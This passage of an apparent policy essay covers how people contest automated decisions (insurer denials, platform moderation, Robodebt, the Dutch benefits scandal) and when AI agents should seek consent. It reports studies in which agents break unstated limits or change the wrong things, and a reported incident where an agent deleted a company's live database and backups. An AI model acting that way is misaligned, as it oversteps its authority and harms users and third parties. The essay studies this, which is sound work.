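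KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses data that insurers must report to the government. KFF is a health-policy research organisation. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. These rates imply that appeals fully or partly reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of the total.

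This is the share of all denials that insurers reversed. The share of *errors* they corrected depends on how many denials were wrong. The best evidence on that is an audit published in 2022 by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Investigators drew a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and physicians examined some of the medical records. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

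ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the resulting impression misleading and pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. The estimate rests on only 33 of 247 denials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 18%. But because the sample was random, it is much better evidence of the error rate than any number of appeals.

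If 13% of the 2024 denials were also wrong, there were about 533,000 errors, and appeals fixed 71% of them if each of the 380,000 reversals corrected an error. If instead the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 3.3 million errors and appeals fixed 11.5%. Both estimates are compatible with an overturn rate of 80.7%. The 71% estimate is probably too high, because many reversals happen after a doctor supplies a missing document. The 11.5% estimate is probably too low, because people tend to appeal their stronger cases.

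Plaintiffs suing insurers have treated the overturn rate as the error rate. Ziegler (2026), in a *Columbia Law Review* note on AI-generated denials, describes lawsuits that allege error rates of up to 90% for some models, in one lawsuit because insurers allegedly reversed more than 90% of the denials. She points out that strong cases and new information both inflate such figures, but still finds them worryingly high.

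HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, usually after a hospital stay, at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals, so about 17% of all denials were reversed. Its companion, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that the same insurers overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. Since the insurers and the appeal route were the same, generous reviewers probably don't explain the 95% rate. More mistakes in the initial denials, or stronger cases among those appealed, would explain it better.

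The contractor naviHealth, which belongs to the same group as the insurer UnitedHealthcare, processed half of the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14% of them, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. HHS OIG wants the government to collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor, so it can regularly spot such patterns.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a 2025 overturn rate of 67% in Medicare Advantage. That figure covers only standard, non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, so it doesn't show that the rate fell from 80.7%. The new disclosure rules don't require insurers to publish how many people appealed, so nobody can repeat the calculation from the published data.

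In the 2025 figures, the overturn rate was lower in other insurance programmes, at 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Unlike in those programmes, a Medicare Advantage insurer that rejects an appeal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. The inspector general's office has suggested that this makes insurers review their own denials more carefully. If so, part of Medicare Advantage's higher rate reflects a better appeals process.

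### Removed posts and closed accounts

The EU's figures are larger and harder to interpret. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves in the first two years of the DSA. Platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, by the blogger Maynard, tallies the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The very large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of them.

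Reversal rates differ widely between platforms. SHEIN, an online shop, reversed 93.5% of contested decisions, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube may make better first decisions than TikTok, or its reviewers may be stricter. It may also receive more baseless complaints, as it reported about 1.5 million suspensions of users for submitting manifestly unfounded ones. Google Search logged 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

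None of this shows what share of errors appeals correct. Users contest only a small part of the billions of moderation decisions that platforms make each year, but many of the uncontested decisions remove spam that nobody would defend. Platforms have to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but they measure this themselves. An independent audit of a random sample of uncontested removals would be much more informative.

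Very few disputes go to the outside bodies that the nurse in Lyon could use. Maynard counts 14,989 in the half-year and 7,770 decisions, of which 85.5% went against the platform. That looks damning until one sees how these bodies reach their decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) breaks down its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
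| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of all these decisions, but 59% of those in which someone looked at the content. The 85.5% figure probably includes many default decisions too. For removals under nudity rules, like the nurse's, reviewers overturned 111 of 229 (48%).

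People who lost an account did worse: Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, because the platforms were mostly unable or unwilling to send the post that had led to the suspension. A default decision is in the user's favour but isn't binding, and the centre still doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

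Where the reviewer can't enforce the result, the calculation must therefore also include the share of reversals that the organisation carries out. If Aisha's bank ignored half of its 48 reversals, it would have corrected 24 errors, or 4.8%.

### Robodebt

These percentages are based on the assumption that each error is separate. When a single faulty rule produces all the errors, successful individual appeals may leave the rule in place, as happened in Australia.

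From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the software calculated that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. She received a bill unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

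The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Officials had previously examined roughly 20,000 discrepancies a year, but at its height the scheme issued roughly 20,000 notices in a week.

Some people challenged their debts and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. The department accepted these rulings without appealing to the tribunal's higher level, where the decisions would have been public. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at Carney's level, so other recipients and their lawyers could easily remain unaware of the rulings. The decisions also didn't bind the department in other cases, and the software went on averaging incomes for more than two years.

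Many recipients couldn't see the mistake either, because the letters didn't explain the averaging clearly. Others assumed that a government computer was right, or paid because they had no old payslips. When Madeleine Masterton went to court in 2019 with Victoria Legal Aid's help, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the ground for her case.

Legal Aid then supported a second test case, brought by Deanna Amato. The government's own chief legal adviser on such questions concluded that the method was unlawful, and in November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded Amato's case. A class action followed. The government announced in 2020 that it would refund the money, including to people who had never appealed. In 2023, a royal commission reported that lawyers had advised the department as early as 2014 that the scheme might need new legislation.

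### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands who appealed met a different obstacle, because for years the courts agreed with the tax office. The office paid childcare benefits in advance and could reclaim them if something was wrong with the application. From 2013 it used software trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. For years the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff weren't told why the software had selected a case.

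The software was one of several causes. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they used a particular childcare agency. The worst damage came from a rule that officials applied after selecting someone. A parent who had failed to pay or document a small part of their own contribution could have to repay the entire year's benefit. Debts of tens of thousands of euros were common. The tax office has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

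Parents who objected waited a long time and often received incomplete files. Those who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, held until October 2019 that the law required full repayment. Before then, anyone judging the tax office by its overturn rate might have thought that its decisions were sound. A random audit using the same rule would also have missed these errors, because finding them required questioning the rule itself.

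The people who did so mostly worked outside the appeal system. The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that many of her clients had been treated the same way. The national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017, and two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept investigating. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

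The two countries also organised redress differently. Most affected Australians got their money back without applying, because the government could identify the debts based on averages. Dutch parents had to apply, and nearly 70,000 did. Each application then needed its own assessment, so many parents waited years.

### The burden of appealing

Critics of individual rights can use these cases to make the strong objection that a right to contest leaves the work of finding errors to the people just harmed by them, who may have lost their income or be in hospital. Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* argues more generally that legal routes require money and expertise that most people lack.

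HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of nursing-home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, against 11% for everyone else. A Medicare Advantage patient may have to go through five stages of appeal, the last in federal court. Ziegler cites a government audit that found nearly half of the insurers had sent incorrect or incomplete denial letters, which can prevent people from appealing. Michelle Mello and her colleagues also blame confusing letters for some wrong denials going uncorrected, in Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*.

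An insurer can also save money through wrongful denials even if it loses nearly every appeal. Suppose it wrongly denies 100 nursing stays that would cost $10,000 each, and appeals reverse 17 of the denials. The insurer pays $170,000 and saves $830,000, less the cost of handling the appeals. It therefore has little financial reason to change the software or guidelines behind the denials, so later patients have to appeal the same kinds of errors.

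But abolishing individual appeals would also leave the 17 patients without their care, and the driver still needs someone to review his three trips. The more useful replies keep the individual right to appeal and try to make each challenge help more people.

### Challenges on behalf of a group

The simplest way is to let an organisation act for the people affected. The GDPR allows a suitable non-profit to complain for people who authorise it, and the Uber fine began with such a complaint. EU countries may also let such an organisation act without anyone's authorisation, which helps people who don't know that software has harmed them. A representative can also refuse a settlement that cancels one person's debt but leaves the scheme in place. However, these organisations depend on funding and choose their cases, so a small or unpopular group may still have nobody to represent it.

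Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, go further and propose giving groups their own right to contest AI systems. A group could invoke it by showing that a system discriminates against or otherwise harms a particular community or neighbourhood. One representative challenge could then require the organisation to redo its decisions for everyone in the same position. In Australia, such a right could have turned Carney's first ruling into a review of every averaged debt, more than two years before the scheme stopped.

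They also suggest that if a large enough share of the affected people contested a system, the organisation should have to notify the regulator, reassess the risks and perhaps redesign the system. At a higher threshold, the regulator could withdraw it from use. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) also treats collective challenges as a safeguard against mistaken and arbitrary decisions.

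These thresholds don't exist in law. If the number of challenges triggered a review, a company could avoid one by making challenges harder, and a well-organised campaign could force a review of a system that works. Counting only successful challenges would prevent the second problem, but would have failed Dutch parents while the courts were ruling against them. Kaminski and Malgieri add that a lack of challenges should never count as evidence that a system is acceptable. A regulator would therefore want random audits as a second trigger, so that a system used on people who rarely complain could still be reviewed.

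### Using appeals to find other errors

An organisation can act before a group forces it to. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for remedies that fix both outcomes and rules, and the bank can do this with information it already has. Suppose it records the cause of each of its 48 reversals and finds that 30 involve out-of-date debt figures from the same credit bureau. It searches its other refusals for figures from that bureau, checks those figures, and finds 250 more wrong refusals. It then contacts those applicants and offers to reconsider.

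The bank has now corrected 298 of its 500 errors, or 59.6% instead of 9.6%, without any more appeals. Only 60 of the wrongly refused applicants appealed.

A search like this works best for errors caused by a shared fault in the data or software. It works less well for errors that depend on facts only the applicant knows, such as savings at another bank. Even when the search finds an error, the offer of reconsideration may come after the house has been sold. The bank would also be inviting 250 claims it might otherwise never face, so a regulator may have to require the search.

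## Asking for consent before an AI acts on its own reading of a request

A traveller told her AI assistant to "cancel the trips I don't need", and it cancelled a flight she wanted to keep. Her fare was non-refundable, so an appeal would come too late to recover it. The assistant could have protected the fare only by asking her before it cancelled the flight.

Suppose she had four bookings: two train tickets to Hamburg for the same meeting, a weekend in Rome that clashes with a wedding, and a €420 flight to a conference in Lisbon. "Don't need" might cover only duplicates and clashes, or it might also cover trips that a video call could replace. On the second reading, the AI would cancel the Lisbon flight because the conference has a video link, even though she is giving a talk there in person.

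### Four ways of asking

The assistant could ask her in four ways, and each gives her a chance to catch different mistakes.

| Form | Example | What she agrees to | What she can catch | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Should I keep trips that a video call could replace?" | Nothing yet; she supplies information | A doubt that the assistant has identified | Anything the assistant treats as obvious |
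| Restatement | "I'll cancel duplicates, clashes and trips with a video option." | A rule | A wrong meaning of "don't need" | A sensible rule that gives a bad result for one trip |
| Plan | "I'll cancel one Hamburg ticket, Rome and Lisbon, and keep the other Hamburg ticket." | A set of actions | A trip on the wrong list | Costs that the plan leaves out, and mistakes in carrying it out |
| Single confirmation | "Cancel the Lisbon flight on 12 May? You will lose €420." | One action | The wrong booking or an unexpected cost | A trip that the assistant wrongly keeps |

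A user's answer to a clarifying question isn't permission to act. If she replies "keep the work trips", the assistant still has to decide whether a second ticket to Hamburg is for a work trip, and she hasn't seen that decision.

She might well accept the restatement too, without remembering that the conference has a video link. The plan would probably alert her, because it names Lisbon. It should also list the trips the assistant will keep, since the assistant will never ask her to confirm a cancellation it doesn't propose.

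### What makes consent count

The GDPR sets conditions for consent to the use of personal data. They apply directly when an organisation relies on consent for an automated decision under Article 22, but they don't settle whether someone has agreed to cancel a flight. They still make a useful checklist for designers, because European regulators have worked out in detail when a "yes" is worthless. The main source is the European Data Protection Board, in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Applied to the traveller, the conditions would mean:

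- Freely given: she must be able to refuse without suffering for it, and to accept one thing without accepting another. If her only options are "cancel all three" and "stop", she has to give up Lisbon to get rid of Rome. She should be able to tick each trip separately.
- Specific: a permission to "manage my travel", which she gave when she installed the assistant, is too vague. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary of the guidelines, rejects "improving user experience" as a purpose for the same reason.
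- Informed: she must know what she is agreeing to, in plain language, before she agrees. Here that includes the €420.
- Unambiguous: she has to do something that clearly means yes. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so the assistant couldn't announce that it will cancel in ten minutes unless she objects.
- Withdrawable: changing her mind must be as easy as agreeing. Under the GDPR, withdrawal stops further use of the data but leaves earlier use lawful. That would be little comfort once the airline has cancelled the ticket, so the assistant might wait an hour after she agrees before it contacts the airline.

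The "explicit" consent that Article 22 requires is stricter, because the person must make an express statement. Ticking a box labelled "I consent" would be enough, but not one labelled "it is clear to me that my data will be processed". An organisation can also ask twice, for instance by having the person reply "I agree" to an email and then enter a code from a text message. Two steps would be excessive for a duplicate train ticket, but they might make the person pause before agreeing to a €420 flight.

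The organisation must also be able to prove that the person consented, and the EDPB suggests that it keep a copy of the information it showed them. A log entry that reads "user approved" would not help the traveller much in a dispute. She would need the exact wording of the request to show whether it mentioned the fare.

### What a human assistant could do

A human secretary with the same instruction would come under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarises the US rules, and American courts often follow it although it isn't a statute. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agents have actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants them to act that way.

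Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text, reproduces the Restatement's test for a reasonable interpretation. If the secretary knows what the traveller means by her words, that meaning governs. Otherwise the secretary must read her words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context, any circumstances the secretary has notice of, and the duty to act loyally for the traveller's benefit.

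If the traveller has said before that "trips I don't need" means duplicates, the secretary has no authority to cancel Lisbon. The same is probably true if the secretary handles the traveller's email and has seen the invitation to speak. But if nothing suggested that the traveller was speaking, and she usually attends conferences by video, a court might find the secretary's interpretation reasonable. The secretary would then have had authority to cancel the flight, even though the traveller wanted to keep it, and the traveller would bear the loss.

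Authority also extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the task. A driver delivering a package across the country can buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. But routine acts can have consequences beyond the task. In one of the Restatement's examples, a photographer authorises her business manager to endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands that this doesn't include making other agreements. A magazine's cheque has a line on the back stating that endorsement releases all claims against the magazine. Under the Restatement's test, the manager has no authority to release those claims, even though the photographer asked for cheques to be endorsed. A cancel button that also forfeits the fare creates a similar problem.

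The traveller may be bound by the cancellation even if the secretary had no actual authority. If the traveller led the airline to reasonably believe that the secretary acts for her, the secretary has apparent authority, and the airline can treat the cancellation as the traveller's own. She would then have to recover the €420 from the secretary.

These rules don't apply straightforwardly to software. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act, and its commentary treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. The traveller therefore can't assume that her assistant, or the company that developed it, owes her a secretary's duties. A designer could still adopt the test of a reasonable interpretation. It would be a demanding standard, because an assistant with access to her whole inbox could find the speaking invitation in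 seconds.

### Approval after the fact

If the secretary exceeded her authority by cancelling the Hamburg ticket, the traveller can approve the cancellation later. This is ratification, which the American Law Institute defines as affirming an earlier act so that it takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. It is useful when an agent guesses well, because the person they act for then only has to agree.

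The conditions are stricter than that exchange suggests. DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and approve specific conduct. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for US federal juries, *4.7 Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision". If the assistant tells the traveller that it has "tidied up" her bookings and she replies "thanks", she hasn't approved the loss of a flight, because she doesn't know about it.

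DeMott describes a lawyer who settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by accepting that money. A Colorado appeals court held in 2008 that he had not clearly done so, because nothing in the fund's paperwork had told him that taking the money would ratify the settlement.

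Agency law is more willing than the GDPR to treat silence as approval. A principal who learns of an unauthorised act and keeps its benefits, or who hasn't objected to similar acts before, may have ratified it without saying so. In most legal systems, the principal can't ratify only the attractive part of a transaction at the other party's expense. The traveller couldn't accept the airline's refund of airport taxes as part of the cancellation and also insist that the cancellation never happened.

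The Restatement does protect her if she ratifies only to limit the damage. Suppose the airline offers a €100 voucher to anyone who accepts a cancellation within a day. If she takes it, the cancellation may bind her, but she would probably keep her claim against the secretary for the remaining €320.

It is less clear whether anyone can ratify what software did on its own. The American Law Institute reports a US case in which consumers argued that several companies had ratified an unlawful text message. The court rejected the argument because the company that sent the message had not been an agent of the others.

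### Do AI agents ask?

Researchers have mostly studied this by taking tasks with a known right answer, removing some of the instructions, and recording whether the AI agent asks for what is missing.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI agents it tested usually don't ask for clarification when a request is underspecified. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks such as setting directory permissions and writing sales reports. Each model ran in four harnesses, which are the software that supplies a model with information and tools. Some of the 20,160 runs gave full instructions, while in others the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do were made vague or removed. Agents in three of the harnesses asked for clarification in about 9% to 11% of the underspecified runs, and agents in the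 fourth asked in 26.6%.

When the researchers removed the stated limits, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks and broke the intended limits in every one of them. This is a harsh test, because an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has stated. Still, a finished task is poor evidence that the principal would have agreed to the agent's method.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied what makes an agent ask before acting. They gave 2,208 instructions for routine software maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, to five combinations of model and harness, using the models Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. They varied how clearly an instruction stated the intended action, how clearly it identified the object, and how much harm a mistake could do.

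Agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination. They asked more often as the object became less clear, but not consistently more often as the intent became vaguer. Higher stakes made almost no difference, as agents acted in 65.5% of low-stakes runs and 64.0% of high-stakes ones. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination.

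Ji and colleagues think agents ask questions when an object is unclear because they can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, as in "Which Hamburg ticket?" The phrase "don't need" leaves the user's intent vague, so an assistant that behaved like these agents could easily guess instead of asking.

Developers can get a model to ask more often without changing the model itself. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its own company's harness and 10.5% in another, possibly because the first has a built-in way to question the user. Training also helps. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask that did so on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

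The test closest to the traveller's situation is *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which has 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps. In some tasks the agent lacks information, and in others it needs approval or has to report that the task is impossible. The best system succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks. Developers have released stronger models since most of these experiments, and those models may ask more often or guess better.

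### What asking gains and what it costs the user

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking questions helps AI agents. They removed details from tasks and let agents question a simulated user, a language model that had the missing details. The table gives their results for 100 tasks that involve several software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

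| Model | Success without asking | Success when able to ask | Attempts with a question | Questions per attempt, where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 1.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 1.05 |

With full instructions, the same models succeeded on 87% to 100% of the tasks, so asking recovered much but not all of the loss. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. The models differed more on coding tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and gained 22 points, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

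Agents also ask fewer questions when they are told the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet in one version that the user was waiting to answer, and in another that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Sonnet asked 266 questions in the first version and 124 in the second. The gain in task completion from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points.

An agent that asks for missing information late in a task may gain almost nothing from the answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points in a task. Agents that learned the true goal after 10% of the work succeeded on 78% of the tool-use tasks, close to the 80% they managed with full instructions. Agents that learned it after 30% of the work succeeded on 50%, and those that learned it after 70% did no better than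 agents that were never told, which succeeded on 40%. Information about which file or data source to use kept its value until about halfway through. The samples were small, with 5 to 28 pairs of task and model for each kind of information.

In 300 further sessions, the agents could ask at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash again never asked. If an assistant is already halfway through the traveller's bookings when it asks what "don't need" means, it may have cancelled the Lisbon booking by then.

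The user also has to be able to answer the questions. The traveller can easily say whether she is speaking in Lisbon, but she probably doesn't know which fare rules apply to her ticket. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from reports of software faults, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model to ask only about gaps that mattered and that a typical user could fill. The coding agent did as well with this model's questions as with GPT-5's, though the small model asked an average of 3.0 per report to GPT-5's 5.1. Extra questions often brought no improvement, and some made results worse by adding irrelevant material.

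An agent can also save effort by choosing which tasks to ask about. In *Clarify When Necessary* (2025), Zhang and Choi allowed a language model to ask in only 10% of cases. Their method picked the cases where the user's intention was most uncertain, which improved performance twice as much as picking cases at random.

None of these experiments measured how much effort real people spend answering questions. The simulated users replied immediately, knew the answer and never lost patience, and in *AM-Bench* nobody replied. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking questions by substituting results from runs with full instructions. The number of questions is only a rough measure of the burden on users, since one question about a forgotten booking may take longer to answer than five about seat preferences.

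### When the request hides the choice

Even if the assistant asks, the traveller may agree to something she doesn't want. "Cancel three bookings?" describes the plan accurately, but she would answer differently if she knew that one of the three is Lisbon and that the fare is non-refundable.

A request for consent can also combine several choices. If the assistant asks "Shall I cancel Rome and Lisbon and move Hamburg to Tuesday?", the user can't tell whether saying "yes" to one part commits her to the others. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions, and the most common fault it found was asking several things at once.

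The assistant writes the consent request, so it also frames the options. "Cancel Lisbon and free up three days?" and "Cancel Lisbon and lose €420?" describe the same action, but many people would answer them differently. The assistant may also leave out an option, such as moving the flight for a fee. A developer that earns a commission on new bookings has a reason to favour some options over others. A human agent with such a conflict of interest could rely on the principal's consent only after acting in good faith and disclosing the material facts.

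The wording of a request can mislead her even when nobody has anything to gain. If the assistant has mistaken the conference for a holiday, it may ask "Cancel your Lisbon break?", and she may not realise that this means the conference. The request should therefore include the airline's booking details as well as the assistant's summary, so that she can compare them.

### Approval by habit

People who get many requests for consent stop reading them. The EDPB calls this "click fatigue", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem, approval fatigue, among users of the company's coding agent.

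According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. A better test of how carefully people check requests is an experiment in which researchers replaced one request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

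The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were low from the beginning.

The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may do so more often to ask for improvements than to prevent harm, but they are evidently reading the plans. Users see plans less often than permission requests, and plans describe the work in terms that users care about. For the traveller, one plan with names, dates and costs would probably work better than a series of confirmations.

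People who get too many permission requests tend to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips requests. Under the GDPR's standard, such blanket permission would hardly count as specific consent to whatever the agent does later. Anthropic's automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky, and the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This greatly reduces the number of requests, but the software then approves or blocks most actions in the user's place.

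### People nobody asked

Suppose the traveller booked the Rome weekend for herself and a friend. She reads the plan carefully, sees the price and approves the cancellation. Her consent meets every condition above, but her friend loses his hotel room without being asked.

The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An AI agent that was supposed to be working on a test version reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups, which disrupted the rental businesses. A confirmation request might have let PocketOS stop the deletion. But if an employee had approved the request out of habit, the disruption would have been the same, and the rental businesses would have had no say in either case.

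Some users supervise an agent more closely when its work involves other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent work on his own code without asking him, but checks each step when it reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. His colleagues benefit, but they rely on his judgement and haven't consented to anything.

An assistant could do something similar by checking bookings for other names. It could warn the traveller that the Rome booking includes her friend, and offer to message him before cancelling it. This works for one friend whose name is on the booking, but PocketOS's agent could not have consulted every customer of every rental business. They could only complain afterwards.

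## Choosing between consent beforehand and challenge afterwards

Nobody asked the traveller's friend before he lost his hotel room in Rome, so he could only complain afterwards. For the traveller herself, the assistant's designer could choose whether the assistant would ask her first, or act and leave her to complain if it got something wrong.

| | Consent beforehand | Challenge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
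| Who speaks | The principal, or whoever has the right to refuse | The decision subject, if the procedure admits them |
| What they know | The request and the planned action | The actual result and, with a good notice, the reasons |
| Who takes the first step | The assistant or the organisation | The person who suffered the harm |
| Whether harm can be undone | It never happens, if the person catches the mistake | Only as far as the loss is repairable |
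| Whether others learn from the case | Seldom, because a refused action leaves no dispute to examine | Yes, if the organisation looks for similar errors |
| What happens if the person stays silent | The assistant does nothing | The decision stands |

Failing to respond can harm people under either approach. If the traveller misses the assistant's question, she keeps her Lisbon flight, but she also keeps the duplicate Hamburg ticket and may miss the refund deadline. If the driver doesn't respond when the company closes his account, he stays locked out. Asking first therefore works best where doing nothing is fairly safe. A bank that suspects someone has stolen a card does better to block the payment at once and let the owner object.

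Consent also presupposes that the person is entitled to refuse. The traveller can choose to keep or cancel the trips, but if a ride-hailing company needed a driver's consent to close his account, a driver who had committed fraud could keep his account by refusing. The company can at most give the driver a hearing before it decides.

Where consent is possible, it most helps people who would never complain. In the earlier example, Aisha's bank wrongly refused 500 applicants, and only 60 of them appealed. A traveller who is asked for consent beforehand doesn't have to notice a mistake, prove it and find someone to listen. She can answer in a few seconds, while she still has her ticket.

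The case for relying on challenges is that asking for consent beforehand burdens everyone because of mistakes that affect a few. If an assistant misreads one request in ten and checks every request before acting, 90 of every 100 questions interrupt someone it had understood correctly. People who challenge a decision also know the outcome, which they could only have guessed at beforehand. One successful challenge can also lead an organisation to correct the same error for people who never noticed it.

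### A rule for when to ask

A designer can weigh these considerations for a single request with a simple calculation. It is only an illustration, since the designer would have to estimate most of the inputs. The table shows the calculation for the Lisbon flight, with the fare rounded to €400, and for an email the assistant might put in the wrong folder.

| Symbol | Meaning | Flight | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
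| p | Chance that the assistant has misread the request | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| q | Chance that asking catches the misreading | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| k | Cost of asking, mostly the user's time | €1 | €1 |
| L | Loss if the assistant acts on a misreading | €400 | €10 |
| d | Chance that the user later challenges the action | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| r | Share of the loss that a challenge repairs | 0.5 | 1 |
| h | Cost of making the challenge | €20 | €0.50 |

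If the assistant acts on a misreading, the user loses L. On average a later challenge recovers d·r·L of this and costs d·h. A misreading that gets through therefore costs, on average,

L(1 − d·r) + d·h.

If the assistant acts without asking, the expected cost is p times this amount. If it asks first, the user always pays k, but a misreading gets through with a chance of only p(1 − q). Asking is cheaper when

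k < p·q·[L(1 − d·r) + d·h].

For the flight, the amount in brackets is €400 × 0.75 + €10 = €310, and the right side is 0.1 × 0.8 × €310 = €24.80. The assistant should ask, because a question costs only €1. For the email, the amount in brackets is €10 × 0.1 + €0.45 = €1.45, and the right side is about €0.12. The assistant should file the email without asking.

These answers don't depend much on the exact value of p. Asking about the flight is worth €1 unless the chance of a misreading is below about 0.4%. Asking about the email is worth it only if that chance is above 86%, and an assistant that unsure of its interpretation probably shouldn't act on it. Asking about the flight is still worthwhile even if the user often approves out of habit. If the user catches only one misreading in twenty (q = 0.05), the right side is still €1.55.

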